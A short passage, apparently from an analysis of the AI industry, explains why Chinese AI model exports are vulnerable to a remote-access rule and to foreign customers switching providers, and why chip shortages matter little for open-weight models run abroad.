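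Chinese AI exports are more exposed than domestic services, because the remote-access rule directly affects Chinese companies that run large services abroad and because foreign customers can switch. A programmer in Berlin who uses a Chinese model through an online platform can often move to an American one in minutes, so a developer that falls behind in quality loses foreign customers much sooner than domestic ones. This is one reason Sun worries about Moonshot and Z.ai, which have supplied models to American clients.

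Once a Chinese open-weight model is trained, foreign cloud companies can run it on their own chips, so a shortage of inference chips in China hardly affects exports of these models. Future exports depend almost entirely on whether Chinese developers can keep training models that foreigners want to use.
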